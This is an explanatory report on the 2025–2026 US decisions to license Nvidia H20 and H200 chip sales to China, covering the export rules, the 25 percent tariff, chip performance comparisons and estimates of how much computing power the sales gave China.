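# Nvidia H20 and H200 sales to China: estimates of their effect on Chinese AI capability

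## What did the United States permit, and on what terms?

The American company Nvidia designs most of the chips used to build and run large AI models. Since 2022 the United States has restricted which of those chips Nvidia may sell to China. President Donald Trump's administration loosened the restrictions twice in 2025. In the summer it agreed to license the H20, a chip Nvidia had made for the Chinese market, and in December Trump announced that he would also allow the H200, a much more powerful chip. Supporters and critics of both decisions argue mostly about how much compute (computing power for AI) the sales would give China and how much that would matter.

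### How the rules measure a chip

AI developers use compute for training, which builds a model by adjusting its internal numbers against huge amounts of data, and for inference, which runs the finished model for users or for research. In both, the chip multiplies and adds numbers, and it works faster but less precisely when it stores each number in fewer bits (binary digits). Analysts usually compare chips by their speed at 8 bits. One H200 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, a rate used as a unit called the H200-equivalent. But memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip moves data to and from its memory, often limits how fast inference runs.

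American export rules fold speed and bit length into one number, total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the operation

*Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (Federal Register, 2026), a presidential proclamation on chip tariffs, gives the official definition of total processing performance (TPP), with a worked example, in its annex. A chip that performs 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits has a TPP of 4,800, as does one that performs 300 trillion at 16 bits. If a chip scores differently in different formats, the highest score counts. The H200 has a TPP of about 15,800 (1,979 × 8).

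Estimates of the sales' effect also depend on whether the chips are compared with a country's stock of compute (everything it has installed) or its flow (what it adds in a year). The same shipment can look very large against China's yearly flow and fairly modest against the American stock.

### The controls of 2022 and 2023, and the H20

In August 2022, the US government imposed licence requirements on exports of Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips to China, according to a later Nvidia quarterly report. The Biden administration announced the full policy on 7 October 2022. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, an early analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes the policy as a landmark in US-China relations. DW reported that the administration was worried the Chinese military would use the chips. In October 2023, the government added new performance thresholds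 that extended the controls to the A800 and H800, which Nvidia had designed for China after the first round.

Nvidia's main objection has consistently been that the controls push foreign customers to design American chips out of their products and encourage investment in competitors not subject to US rules.

Nvidia responded to the limits by making chips that came as close to the American thresholds as possible, according to Nellis and Freifeld's April 2025 Reuters report, *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*. The H20 was the best of these that it could still sell in China. Nvidia had cut the chip's arithmetic speed but kept its connections to memory and other chips fast, so it was slow for training compared with Nvidia's unrestricted chips but competitive with some of them for inference.

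### April to August 2025: the H20 blocked, then licensed

The Trump administration objected to those fast connections. On 9 April 2025 it told Nvidia that the company needed a licence to sell China the H20, or any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its bandwidth to other chips, or a combination of the two. Five days later it added that the requirement would last indefinitely. Its stated reason was the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer, a use that American rules had restricted since 2022. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, argued that this was already happening, pointing to Tencent, a Chinese internet company that had installed H20s in a facility used to train a large model.

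Nvidia (2025) reported $4.6 billion of H20 sales for the quarter and a $4.5 billion charge for stock and purchase commitments that the new requirement had left without a market. Critics of the requirement thought it self-defeating. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), another Washington think tank, accepted in *Export Controls Chip Away US AI Leadership* (2025) that the government should keep advanced chips out of Chinese military systems, but argued that blocking a chip designed to meet the government's own rules went too far and left openings for Chinese rivals.

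In July 2025 the administration reversed itself and told Nvidia that it would grant the licences. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argued publicly that selling China a weaker chip would keep Chinese developers on American technology. The Institute for Progress had objected in April that the chip was useful in supercomputers, and that objection still applied.

The licences began to arrive in August. Officials said they expected the government to receive 15 percent or more of the revenue from licensed sales, though according to Nvidia they never published a regulation requiring this. Such a regulation would have been awkward because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. Nvidia sold little under the licences. It reported about $60 million in H20 revenue from them in *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*, part of its February 2026 annual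 report.

### Autumn 2025: no to Blackwell, yes to the H200

Nvidia also hoped to sell China the B30A, a cut-down chip from Blackwell, the generation after the H200's. The administration refused in the autumn of 2025. Trump wanted the most advanced chips to stay with American users. Profit's *US to allow Nvidia H200 chip shipments to China, Trump says* (2025) cites an unnamed source who said officials believed that sending China no American chips would help Huawei, the leading Chinese chip designer, to sell its own. According to the source, they saw the H200 as a compromise between sending no chips and sending Blackwell chips.

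Trump announced the compromise on social media on 8 December 2025. The United States would let Nvidia ship H200s to "approved customers" in China, on conditions that protected national security, and would take 25 percent. A White House official confirmed the figure, according to ARY News' *US to allow Nvidia H200 chip shipments to China, Trump says*, and the same approach was to cover other American chip firms such as AMD and Intel. The deal excluded Blackwell and its successor, Rubin. Trump (2025) gave mostly economic reasons, citing American jobs, manufacturing and taxpayers. He also blamed Biden's rules for making companies spend billions on "degraded" products that nobody wanted. The H20 was a degraded chip made to comply with those rules, but the claim that nobody wanted such products understates its sales.

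The obvious complaint was that the H200 had not been degraded in this way. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Nvidia Shift Hands Xi an Opening on Security Curbs* (2025) says the decision diluted years of security safeguards and would give China chips at least a generation ahead of its own best technology.

### The rule of 13 January 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that licenses chip exports, set the legal terms five weeks later in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). BIS filed the rule on 13 January 2026, and it took effect on 15 January without a public comment period.

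The main change is that BIS now reviews applications case by case, instead of starting from a presumption of denial, for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. BIS names the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples, but weaker chips, including the older H100, also fall within the limits. The chip must already have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out. The change covers only exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. The presumption of denial still applies to shipments from third countries and to Chinese companies' data centres abroad.

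To get case-by-case review, an exporter has to certify a list of things:

- It has enough supply that the sale will not delay any American order, existing or new, for any of its advanced chips. Nor will the sale divert factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users.
- Exports of that chip to China and Macau will come to no more than 50 percent of what the company has shipped for use in the United States.
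- The buyer is not a military, intelligence or weapons user, and no such user will get remote access to the chips.
- The buyer screens its own customers and protects the chips physically. If it rents out computing time, it must also not pass models trained on the chips to undisclosed users without permission from BIS.
- An independent laboratory with headquarters in the United States will test a sample from every shipment, on American soil, to confirm that the chips match the application.

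Later estimates depend on the 50 percent cap, which BIS measures in units shipped in the preamble but in aggregate TPP in the regulation itself. The two measures give different results only if Nvidia sells China a slower or faster version of the same model. More important, the cap is based on cumulative shipments from the day the chip first went on sale in the United States to the day of the application. It therefore grows only if Americans keep buying that model, and it excludes any chip that Nvidia makes solely for China, as it did the H20.

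*Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (Egan and Sanders, 2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimates that the cap would let China buy nearly 900,000 H200-equivalents, over twice what Chinese factories might make in 2026. This comparison can mislead because the cap is a total that China could use up once, while Chinese factories will produce again the year after.

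The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes that the rule change is necessary to secure the national security benefits of American leadership in AI, and that the conditions should keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. In the BIS press release, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler added that controlled sales of the H200 would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem". BIS does not say in either text how much Chinese compute would be too much. In *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, Tang and Tran (2026) see this as part of an ambiguity throughout the policy, since the government has not settled whether it wants to cap Chinese capability, slow its growth, or only shape the conditions in which it grows.

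Most critics focused on enforcement. McGuire's *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that the rule would block most or all sales if read faithfully and address none of the original concerns if read loosely. (His summary joins the two chip limits with "or", where the regulation has "and".) The supply certification is one example. Egan and Sanders point out that the H200 uses the same TSMC production process as Blackwell, that demand for that capacity far exceeded supply, and that the main makers of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory in AI chips, had already sold their 2026 output. It is hard to see how Nvidia could make H200s for China under those conditions without displacing other production.

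BIS has little leverage once the chips are in China. *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, notes that BIS cannot switch off an H200 remotely, and that a threat to refuse future sales means little to a buyer who already has hundreds of thousands of chips. CNAS suggests that BIS could require chips to report their location, which might expose diversion to military sites. That looks less promising for the H200, since Tang and Tran report that Nvidia's location software seems to work only on Blackwell-class chips.

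The cap is also not a strict limit. An application that fails the conditions reverts to a presumption of denial rather than a ban, and CNAS stresses that the administration can approve exports above the threshold or rewrite the rule at any time.

### The 25 percent tariff

On 14 January, the day after BIS filed its rule, Trump signed a proclamation that wrote his 25 percent charge on chip sales to China into law. It did this through a 25 percent duty on imports of certain advanced chips into the United States, effective 15 January. The duty is officially based on a finding under a 1962 trade law that American dependence on foreign chips threatens national security, not on sales to China. The country fully manufactures only about 10 percent of the chips it needs.

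The testing requirement makes H200s bound for China subject to the duty. The H200 is made outside the United States, so a chip bound for China would normally never enter the country. But BIS requires a test in an American laboratory, so Nvidia has to import the chip, pay the duty, and then export it. Customs often refunds import duty on goods that leave the country again, but the proclamation rules out that refund. It also exempts chips for American data centres, research, start-ups, repairs, consumer products and the public sector, so the duty falls mainly on chips in transit to China.

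The proclamation defines the products by two narrow technical windows rather than by name. One covers a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500 and memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes per second, and the other is a little higher on both. CNAS found that only the H200 and the MI325X fall within one of these windows and also under the BIS limits. CNAS and IAPS make the reasonable guess that the government intends to license those two chips and not the untaxed ones, such as the H100, that the rule would also allow.

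Together, the two measures in effect charge a fee on exports to China. CNAS considers routing the chips through an American laboratory a plausible way around the constitutional ban on export taxes. IAPS doubts that the arrangement would survive in court, but thinks Nvidia and AMD are unlikely to sue because they benefit from the sales. It also considers the amount raised trivial, at most about $6.75 billion, or 0.13 percent of federal tax revenue.

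Neither document approved a sale, so Nvidia still needed licences from BIS. By mid-January, Chinese customs authorities had reportedly told agents that H200s could not enter the country.

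## What can one H20 or one H200 do?

The H200 does arithmetic about 6.7 times as fast as the H20, but it moves data to and from its memory only 1.2 times as fast. So its advantage is very large for training but fairly small for some kinds of inference. The table compares them with the B300, the top chip of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, and the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip when Trump announced the H200 decision. FP8 and FP4 are number formats that use 8 and 4 bits.

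| | H20 | H200 | B300 | Ascend 910C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | 296 | 1,979 | 4,500–5,000 | about 1,500 |
| TPP | 2,368 | 15,832 | 60,000 | 12,032 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 4.0 | 4.8 | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| Approximate price | $10,000–13,000 | $30,000–35,000 | $53,000 | $26,000 |

The Nvidia chips' TPP and bandwidth match the figures in MUFG's *AI Chart Weekly* (2025), and the 910C's come from NDTV's *Trump Okays Nvidia H200 Sales To China*. Prices are the least certain figures in the table. The Institute for Progress's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) collected reported prices for the H20 and B300. It also found H200s at $40,000 to $55,000 in May 2025, but the table uses the lower range listed in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026). The 910C's price is derived from a price-performance figure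 in Blablová and Rahman's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (2025), published for the research group Epoch AI.

The H20's TPP is 296 × 8 = 2,368, against 15,832 for the H200, which gives the ratio of about 6.7.

Nvidia does not seem to publish an H20 datasheet. A would-be buyer who asked for one on its developer forum, in *Do we have manual/datasheet for NVIDIA H20?*, was told to try the sales team. But independent accounts agree on the main numbers. *Exploiting What NVIDIA Profilers Hide* (2026) describes six memory stacks of about 0.67 terabytes per second each, for a total memory bandwidth of about 4.0 terabytes per second.

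### When the H20 keeps up

Inference has two stages. During prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt at once and does a lot of arithmetic on each piece of data it fetches from memory. During decode, it generates the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It has to fetch the model's weights (the numbers set in training) from memory again for each token, so it spends much of its time waiting for data.

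*Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026) turns this into a threshold by dividing a chip's arithmetic speed by its memory bandwidth. For the H20, 296 ÷ 4.0 gives 74 operations per byte. Memory limits any task that needs fewer operations than that for each byte fetched, even on an H20, so the chip's lower arithmetic speed makes almost no difference. The threshold is about 590 for the H100 and, by the same calculation, about 410 for the H200. The H200 is therefore only 1.2 times as fast as the H20 for tasks below 74 operations per byte, but the full 6.7 times as fast for tasks above 410. At 200 operations per byte, it would be about 3.2 times as fast.

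According to *Think Before You Grid-Search*, decode normally falls below the H20's threshold and prefill falls far above it. That makes the H20 a good chip for decode, and at the prices in the table it supplies roughly twice as much memory bandwidth per dollar as the H200 or the B300. But decode isn't always limited by bandwidth. *Exploiting What NVIDIA Profilers Hide* modelled 180 variants of the H20 on one inference workload and predicted that removing up to two of the chip's six memory stacks would barely slow it. On that workload, the H20 seems to be limited by arithmetic throughput instead.

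Training mostly resembles prefill, since developers can process data in large batches. For training, 6.7 is the more relevant ratio.

### Why published multiples disagree

*Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* (2025), by the analysis firm TechInsights, puts the H200 at 13 times the speed of the H20, comparing 3,958 trillion operations per second with 296. Nvidia does list 3,958 as the H200's FP8 speed, but this is a sparse speed, which assumes the developer has set a fixed share of the model's weights to zero so that the chip can skip those multiplications and double its nominal rate. The 296 is a dense speed, with no skipping. Tom's Hardware gives dense speeds of 296 for the H20 and 1,980 for the H100, which has the same arithmetic speed as the H200. The ratio of dense speeds is therefore 6.7, and TechInsights' figure is about twice what it should be.

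This is easy to get wrong because Nvidia also lists 1,979 as the H200's sparse 16-bit speed. The export rules count only dense operations, which avoids the confusion.

Other published multiples are closer. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire correctly puts the H200 at over six times the H20. The Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) gives "almost 6x", perhaps because it counts how much faster the H200 is (5.7 times) rather than how many times as fast (6.7 times).

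Comparisons with Blackwell vary with the numerical precision used. The B300's TPP is 60,000 based on its FP4 speed (15,000 × 4), but would be 40,000 based on its FP8 speed. It therefore has 3.8 times the H200's TPP but is only about 2.5 times as fast at FP8. Precision also affects comparisons with Huawei. McGuire finds the best American chips about five times as powerful as the best Chinese chip by TPP, while Blablová and Rahman find a threefold gap between Huawei's 910C and Nvidia's B200 at 16 bits.

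### The cost of an H200 training cluster

A buyer with slower chips can install more of them, so the cost of a cluster with a given total speed matters more than the speed of one chip. The Institute for Progress (IFP) estimated that cost for training clusters built from eight-chip servers.

| Eight-chip server | FP8 speed (thousand trillion operations per second) | Median cloud rental price | Maximum power |
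|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 16 | $22.58 | 10.2 kW |
| B300 | 36 | $41.24 | 15.1 kW |

Matching one B300 server takes 36 ÷ 16 = 2.25 H200 servers. From Epoch AI's data on 41 training clusters, IFP assumes that a B300 cluster's cost is 71 percent servers, 19 percent networking and 10 percent energy. If the B300 cluster costs 1, the H200 cluster costs:

- Servers: 0.71 × 2.25 × (22.58 ÷ 41.24) = 0.875
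- Networking: 0.19 × 2.25 = 0.428
- Energy: 0.10 × 2.25 × (10.2 ÷ 15.1) = 0.152
- Total: about 1.45

H200s cost more than B300s per unit of FP8 training compute, and IFP rounds the premium to around 50 percent. A fixed budget buys about 70 percent as much of this compute in H200s as in B300s.

The calculation depends heavily on prices. IFP assumes that purchase prices follow the same ratio as rental prices. That might not hold, because rents can fall as a chip ages, while a Chinese buyer would be paying for new hardware. IFP's Blackwell report gives purchase prices of $400,000 to $500,000 for an H200 server in May 2025 and an estimated $530,000 for a B300 server. Using these in the same formula gives 1.8 to 2.1 instead of 1.45. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* gives lower card prices, which produce 1.5 to 1.6 when scaled up to servers at IFP's ratio of ten to one. So 50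 percent looks reasonable for 2026, but towards the low end.

Comparing the H200 with the B300 also makes the H200 look better. A B200 server is as fast as a B300 server at FP8 and rents for $35.40, and the H200's premium over a B200 cluster would be slightly over 60 percent.

IFP published its estimate before the 25 percent charge took legal form. If Chinese buyers paid the whole charge, and it applied to the full price of the server, the total would rise from 1.45 to about 1.67. TechInsights thought supply was tight enough for Nvidia to pass the charge on, but Zuhair, in *NVIDIA Plans to Make H200 AI Chip an Appealing Option*, relayed a report that Nvidia would price the H200 only slightly above the H20 in China. At that price the H200 would beat the B300 on FP8 speed per dollar, but a secondhand report is weak evidence for so large a discount.

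IFP cites a price of about $150,000 for an eight-chip H20 server, which draws 4.2 kW. By the same method, matching one B300 server would take about 15 H20 servers, and the H20 cluster would cost over six times as much as the B300 cluster. Networking makes up nearly half of the H20 cluster's cost, but the method probably overstates this share, because slower chips may not need equally fast connections. Even so, training a large model is very expensive on H20s and moderately expensive on H200s. IFP expects the Chinese government to subsidise at least part of the extra cost.

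### Nvidia's claim of a 30-fold advantage

Nvidia advertises a much larger gap for inference, claiming that the GB200, a Blackwell chip sold in systems of 72, is 30 times as fast as the H200. IFP argues that this compares Blackwell at its best with the H200 at its worst, and reduces the figure in three steps.

| Adjustment | Divide by | Advantage left |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's claim | – | 30 |
| Run both chips at FP8 | 2 | 15 |
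| Connect the H200s equally well | 3.5 | 4.3 |
| Compare per dollar instead of per chip | 2.5 | 1.7 |

Nvidia ran the GB200 at FP4, so the comparison needs adjusting for number format. The GB200 performs 10,000 trillion operations per second at FP4 and half that at FP8.

Nvidia's benchmark used a large mixture-of-experts model, which contains many sub-networks ("experts") and sends each token through only a few of them. Spreading the experts over many chips creates constant network traffic between them. The GB200 system joins all 72 of its chips through NVLink, Nvidia's fastest connection, while H200 servers join only eight. In Nvidia's data, IFP found three points at which the H200's output fell as the cluster grew: from 24 to 17 tokens per second, from 11.5 to 8.5, and from 5.5 to 3. Multiplied together, these drops leave 29 percent of the original efficiency, a 3.5-fold loss.

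It is doubtful that a Chinese buyer could avoid that loss. Nvidia once marketed a system that joined 256 Hopper chips through NVLink, but no longer appears to sell it. IFP speculates that Nvidia disabled larger networks in firmware and that Chinese engineers might restore them. It argues more convincingly that many workloads don't need them. Industry experts told IFP that dense models (which use all their weights for every token) and small mixture-of-experts models suffer little or no penalty. In Nvidia's data, the GB200's advantage on large mixture-of-experts models falls from 30 times to 5 times when each user gets only 4 tokens per second. IFP then divides that advantage by 6 instead of 3.5, which leaves the two chips about equal per dollar. But 4 tokens per second is far below normal commercial speeds, which the same experts put at 70 to over 200.

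The price adjustment of 2.5 is hard to reconcile with IFP's own rental prices, which make a B200 server 1.6 times as expensive as an H200 server and a B300 server 1.8 times as expensive. Systems of 72 chips may cost more per chip, which could explain some of the difference. Dividing by 1.6 to 1.8 instead would leave an advantage of about 2.3 to 2.7 rather than 1.7.

The experts told IFP that Blackwell chips have an advantage of 2.5 to 5 times per dollar over H200s with ordinary eight-chip NVLink when running a typical large mixture-of-experts model at commercial speeds. This range is probably the most relevant for China's leading developers, who build models of this kind and can serve them on such hardware. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes how DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, runs its models on H800s in groups of 32 chips for prefill and 144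 for decode, with slower links between the servers.

### What FP4 could change

The 50 percent premium assumes that American developers train at FP8. The B300 runs three times as fast at FP4 as at FP8, while the H200 cannot do FP4 arithmetic. If developers could use FP4 for all training, a matching H200 cluster would cost about 4.4 times as much as the B300 cluster, up from 1.45 times. IFP therefore puts the H200's training price-performance at 70 percent of the B300's with FP8 and 20 percent with FP4.

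FP4 arithmetic matters less for inference because a chip without it, such as the H200, can store weights in FP4 and convert them to a longer format before the arithmetic. This halves the data the chip has to fetch compared with FP8, which is most of the benefit during decode. However, the conversion can slow inference. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) reports running a DeepSeek model with FP4 expert weights on older AMD chips that have no FP4 arithmetic, and lists unpacking the weights among the main things that slowed it down. Blackwell's FP4 speed could help most during prefill.

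In December 2025, IFP knew of no flagship model trained in FP4. Experts told IFP that AI companies were not yet using Blackwell's extra FP4 speed for training, and that it was unclear whether they would learn to. Previous new formats had taken three to four years to spread.

Four bits can represent only 16 different values, so NVFP4, Nvidia's 4-bit format, gives each block of 16 numbers its own scaling factor. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) describes other measures Nvidia found necessary for stable training, such as spreading out extreme values before conversion and rounding up or down at random so that rounding errors are not all in the same direction.

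The results published in 2026 are promising on quality but show only a modest gain in speed. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) trained a model with 1.3 billion weights and found that the final loss (prediction error) was 0.94 percent higher with Nvidia's recipe than with 16-bit training. An improved recipe cut the gap to 0.59 percent. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026) describes a much longer run, in which a model with 4 billion weights was trained on about 4.5 trillion tokens in NVFP4. Training was only about 20 percent faster than at 16 bits, although Blackwell's peak FP4 speed is at least four times its 16-bit speed. The developers used FP4 only for some of the matrix multiplications and kept the stored weights at 16 bits. Larger models spend more of their time on those multiplications, so they might gain more.

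This evidence comes from small models and doesn't settle whether a frontier company trained a flagship model in FP4 during 2026. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026), which compares recipes on medium-sized models, leaves open whether its conclusions hold for larger production runs. If frontier developers now use FP4 for part of training, matching them with H200s costs between 1.45 and 4.4 times as much. The 20 percent gain in *Dory1.0-4B* is a reason to expect the figure for partial use to be well below 4.4.

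Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, will make the B300 a less useful reference whatever happens with FP4. The server maker Gigabyte's preliminary speeds for a 72-chip Rubin system work out to 17,500 trillion FP8 operations per second per chip, almost nine times the H200's speed. Rubin's speed for FP4 training is twice its FP8 speed.

### The Ascend 910C in practice

The 910C is rated at 76 percent of the H200's processing speed and two-thirds of its memory bandwidth. IFP calculates that the H200 offers 16 percent more processing and 32 percent more bandwidth per dollar. On specifications alone, Chinese developers would gain only modestly from switching to the H200.

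The 910C performs worse in use than its specification suggests. DeepSeek tested it and found that it reached about 60 percent of the H100's performance, according to McGuire and to Blablová and Rahman. Blablová and Rahman apply that 60 percent to the H100's theoretical 16-bit speed of 989 trillion operations per second and get 593 trillion, or about 80 percent of the 910C's own theoretical 752 trillion. Their estimate may be too high, because the H100 itself reached only 700 to 750 trillion in tests by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which they also cite. If DeepSeek compared measured speeds, as seems likely, the 910C reached about 420 to 450 trillion, which is less than 60 percent of its specification.

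A test like this is also a poor guide to performance in large training runs, where software and reliability matter more. Developers often describe CANN, Huawei's software for programming its chips, as unstable and badly documented. Blablová and Rahman report that Huawei has sent teams of engineers to big customers to keep their systems running, and IFP mentions a failed DeepSeek training run on Huawei chips. Training on Chinese hardware is possible, since the Chinese company iFlytek reportedly did it for a language model released in January 2024. But ByteDance and Tencent planned to use Huawei's chips for inference and save their Nvidia chips for training.

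Huawei published a roadmap in September 2025 in which both Ascend chips due in 2026 had a lower TPP than the 910C. McGuire finds that the first chip on the roadmap to beat the H200 is the Ascend 960, due in the last quarter of 2027.

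## How much compute did H20 sales add?

Chinese customers bought roughly 1.4 million H20s before the United States blocked the chip in April 2025, and only about 5,000 more under the licences it granted after it reversed the block in July. The 1.4 million H20s have the combined arithmetic speed of about 210,000 H200s and the combined memory bandwidth of well over a million. Much of the disagreement about the H20 is over which of these measures matters more.

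### Counting the chips

Nvidia does not publish unit sales of the H20, so analysts mostly divide revenue by an estimated price.

The usual figure for 2024 is 1 million H20s, from SemiAnalysis. The Institute for Progress (IFP) uses it as an estimate of Nvidia's production that year. But TechNode (2024) reported the same number in July 2024 as a forecast, with expected revenue of over $12 billion. Epoch AI cites a February 2025 Reuters report in which unnamed analysts put 2024 shipments at about 1 million and revenue at over $12 billion. Those numbers match the forecast so closely that they may have been taken from it.

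For 2025, IFP divides $5.25 billion of sales by a price of $11,500 and gets about 460,000 chips. Of that revenue, Nvidia reported $4.6 billion in H20 sales for the quarter that ended in April 2025, and its chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said in NVIDIA's *NVDA Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) that all of it came before 9 April. The other $650 million or so seems to be a sale in the next quarter to a customer outside China, which Nvidia did not name. In a statement about that sale, quoted in Bishop's *No Nvidia H20 China sales; AI chip capacity* (2025), Nvidia also said that it sold no H20s to customers based in China that quarter. The sale is a little odd, since Kress had said in May that the H20 had no market outside China.

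IFP was estimating the number of chips installed worldwide, so it made sense to include this sale. For China alone, $4.6 billion at $11,500 per chip comes to 400,000 chips in 2025, for a total of about 1.4 million.

Epoch AI's estimate is slightly higher. It assumes that the H20 brought in about 13 percent of Nvidia's revenue from AI computing hardware between February 2024 and April 2025, and that the average price was about $12,200 in 2024 and $11,400 in 2025. Those assumptions give:

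- February 2024 to January 2025: 13 percent of $102.3 billion is $13.3 billion, which buys about 1.09 million chips
- February to April 2025: $4.6 billion buys about 0.40 million chips
- Total: about 1.49 million chips for $17.9 billion

This matches the 1,495,352 H20s that ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* takes from Epoch AI's data, and the "almost 18 billion dollars" in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). The evidence is far too imprecise to support an exact count. Epoch AI's price ranges alone ($10,000 to $15,000 in 2024 and $10,000 to $13,000 in 2025) are consistent with 1.2 million to 1.8 million chips. The 13 percent share is also less certain for 2024 than for 2025, because Epoch AI bases it partly on China's share of Nvidia's revenue that year, whereas Nvidia disclosed the 2025 sales directly. Epoch AI's work on chip ownership also treats every H20 as sold to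 China, although Epoch AI knows of the sale elsewhere and puts it at about $500 million. Nvidia's figure for that sale is $650 million, which would be about 57,000 chips, or 4 percent of the total.

The two estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent, because both use the same $4.6 billion figure for 2025 and similar reports of the chip's price.

Tom's Hardware reports a very different estimate, by the market research firm IDC, that Nvidia shipped 2.2 million cards in China, for a 55 percent market share. These cannot all be H20s, because at $11,500 each they would have cost about $25 billion, far more than Epoch AI estimates China spent on the chip in all the time it was on sale. IDC probably counted Nvidia's cheaper cards as well.

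### Why 1.46 million H20s can equal 218,000 H200s or 1.2 million

The H200 does arithmetic 6.7 times as fast as the H20 but has only 1.2 times its memory bandwidth (4.8 versus 4.0 terabytes per second). The table applies these ratios to IFP's worldwide total of 1.46 million H20s. The middle row is for a task that needs 200 operations for each byte fetched from memory.

| Type of task | H20s needed to match one H200 | H200s that 1.46 million H20s would match |
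|---|---|---|
| Limited by arithmetic, like most training | 6.7 | 218,000 |
| 200 operations per byte | 3.2 | 450,000 |
| Limited by memory bandwidth, like most decode | 1.2 | 1.2 million |

The first and last rows differ by a factor of 5.6, which is much more than the uncertainty about how many chips Nvidia sold.

Most published totals use the first conversion. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts every chip into H100-equivalents by its speed at 8 bits, which it describes as an imperfect proxy. Converting into H200s would give the same result. By this measure, China's H20s come to about 220,000 H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk, using the same method, estimates that China has legally bought about 460,000 H100-equivalents of foreign chips since 2020. The H20 therefore makes up nearly half of China's legal imports, even by the measure least favorable to it.

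The choice of measure can also change which company appears to be China's main supplier. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) finds that Huawei overtook Nvidia as China's largest source of AI computing power after H20 exports stopped, at least in rated arithmetic speed. ChinaTalk puts Huawei's output of the Ascend 910C at about 650,000 chips, or 499,000 H100-equivalents, more than twice the H100-equivalent total for China's H20s. But if each 910C has 3.2 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, together they have only about a third as much as China's H20s.

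IFP estimates that by the end of 2025 the world had installed 3.56 million H100s, H200s and H800s and 3.1 million Blackwell chips. If the 1.46 million H20s are added to that total, they also make up a much smaller share of the 8-bit speed (2 percent) than of the memory bandwidth (about 12 to 14 percent, depending on how many of the other Hopper chips were H200s).

### The dispute of July 2025

When the administration decided to license H20 sales again, officials argued that the chip was inferior and would keep Chinese firms using American technology. Critics replied that the H20 was strong at inference, and that inference was becoming more important.

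The critics had in mind reasoning models and the growing use of reinforcement learning, which both mostly increase the work done in decode, the stage at which the H20 does best. Reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, so each question takes many more tokens. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model to make the successful ones more likely. Generating those attempts is inference, even though it happens during training.

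IFP made a broader version of this argument later in 2025, in its report on the H200. IFP expects more inference compute to allow deeper reasoning and more capable AI agents (systems that carry out tasks over many steps), and possibly to speed up AI research. ChinaTalk goes further on the H20, calling it arguably more powerful than the H100 for serving models.

Both sides were partly right. The H20 has 15 percent of the H200's arithmetic speed, which makes a big difference for training, so "inferior" is a fair description. But that description is relative to chips that China could not legally buy. Compared with the 910C, the main domestic alternative, the H20 had only a fifth of the TPP but 25 percent more memory bandwidth, at half the price or less. For a Chinese company that mainly needed to run models, the H20 was probably the better purchase.

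The critics' case has limits too. Agents often read long documents or large amounts of code, which adds to prefill, where the H20 is slow. Some decode workloads also reach the H20's arithmetic limit before they use all its bandwidth. Reinforcement learning still requires updating the model's weights, which takes a lot of arithmetic. The H20 would therefore be most useful to companies that already had faster chips for training and could use the H20s for generation. Some Chinese companies were in this position, since ChinaTalk estimates that they had bought about 116,000 H800s before October 2023.

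The H20s could therefore replace at most 1.2 million H200s, and few companies would get that much out of them across all their work. The 218,000 figure is too low for almost anyone who uses the chips mainly for inference. The officials' other argument, about keeping China on American technology, depends on whether the sales would slow Chinese chipmakers, which is a separate question from what the chip can do.

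### What followed the reversal

Both sides had reason to expect large sales. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter to April 2025 and could not ship another $2.5 billion because of the new licence requirement. It estimated that it would lose $8 billion in sales the following quarter, according to CRN's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Decries US Export Curbs*. At $11,500 per chip, $8 billion is about 700,000 H20s in three months. Some of that demand may have come from Chinese companies stocking up because they expected a ban, so it might not have lasted.

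By late August Nvidia was more cautious. It thought it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in the quarter to October if geopolitical issues eased (Fortune, 2025). That would be about 170,000 to 430,000 chips. Nvidia left these possible sales out of its official forecast.

Actual sales that quarter were about $50 million. According to TrendForce, a market research firm, Kress said large orders never materialised because of geopolitical tensions and growing competition.

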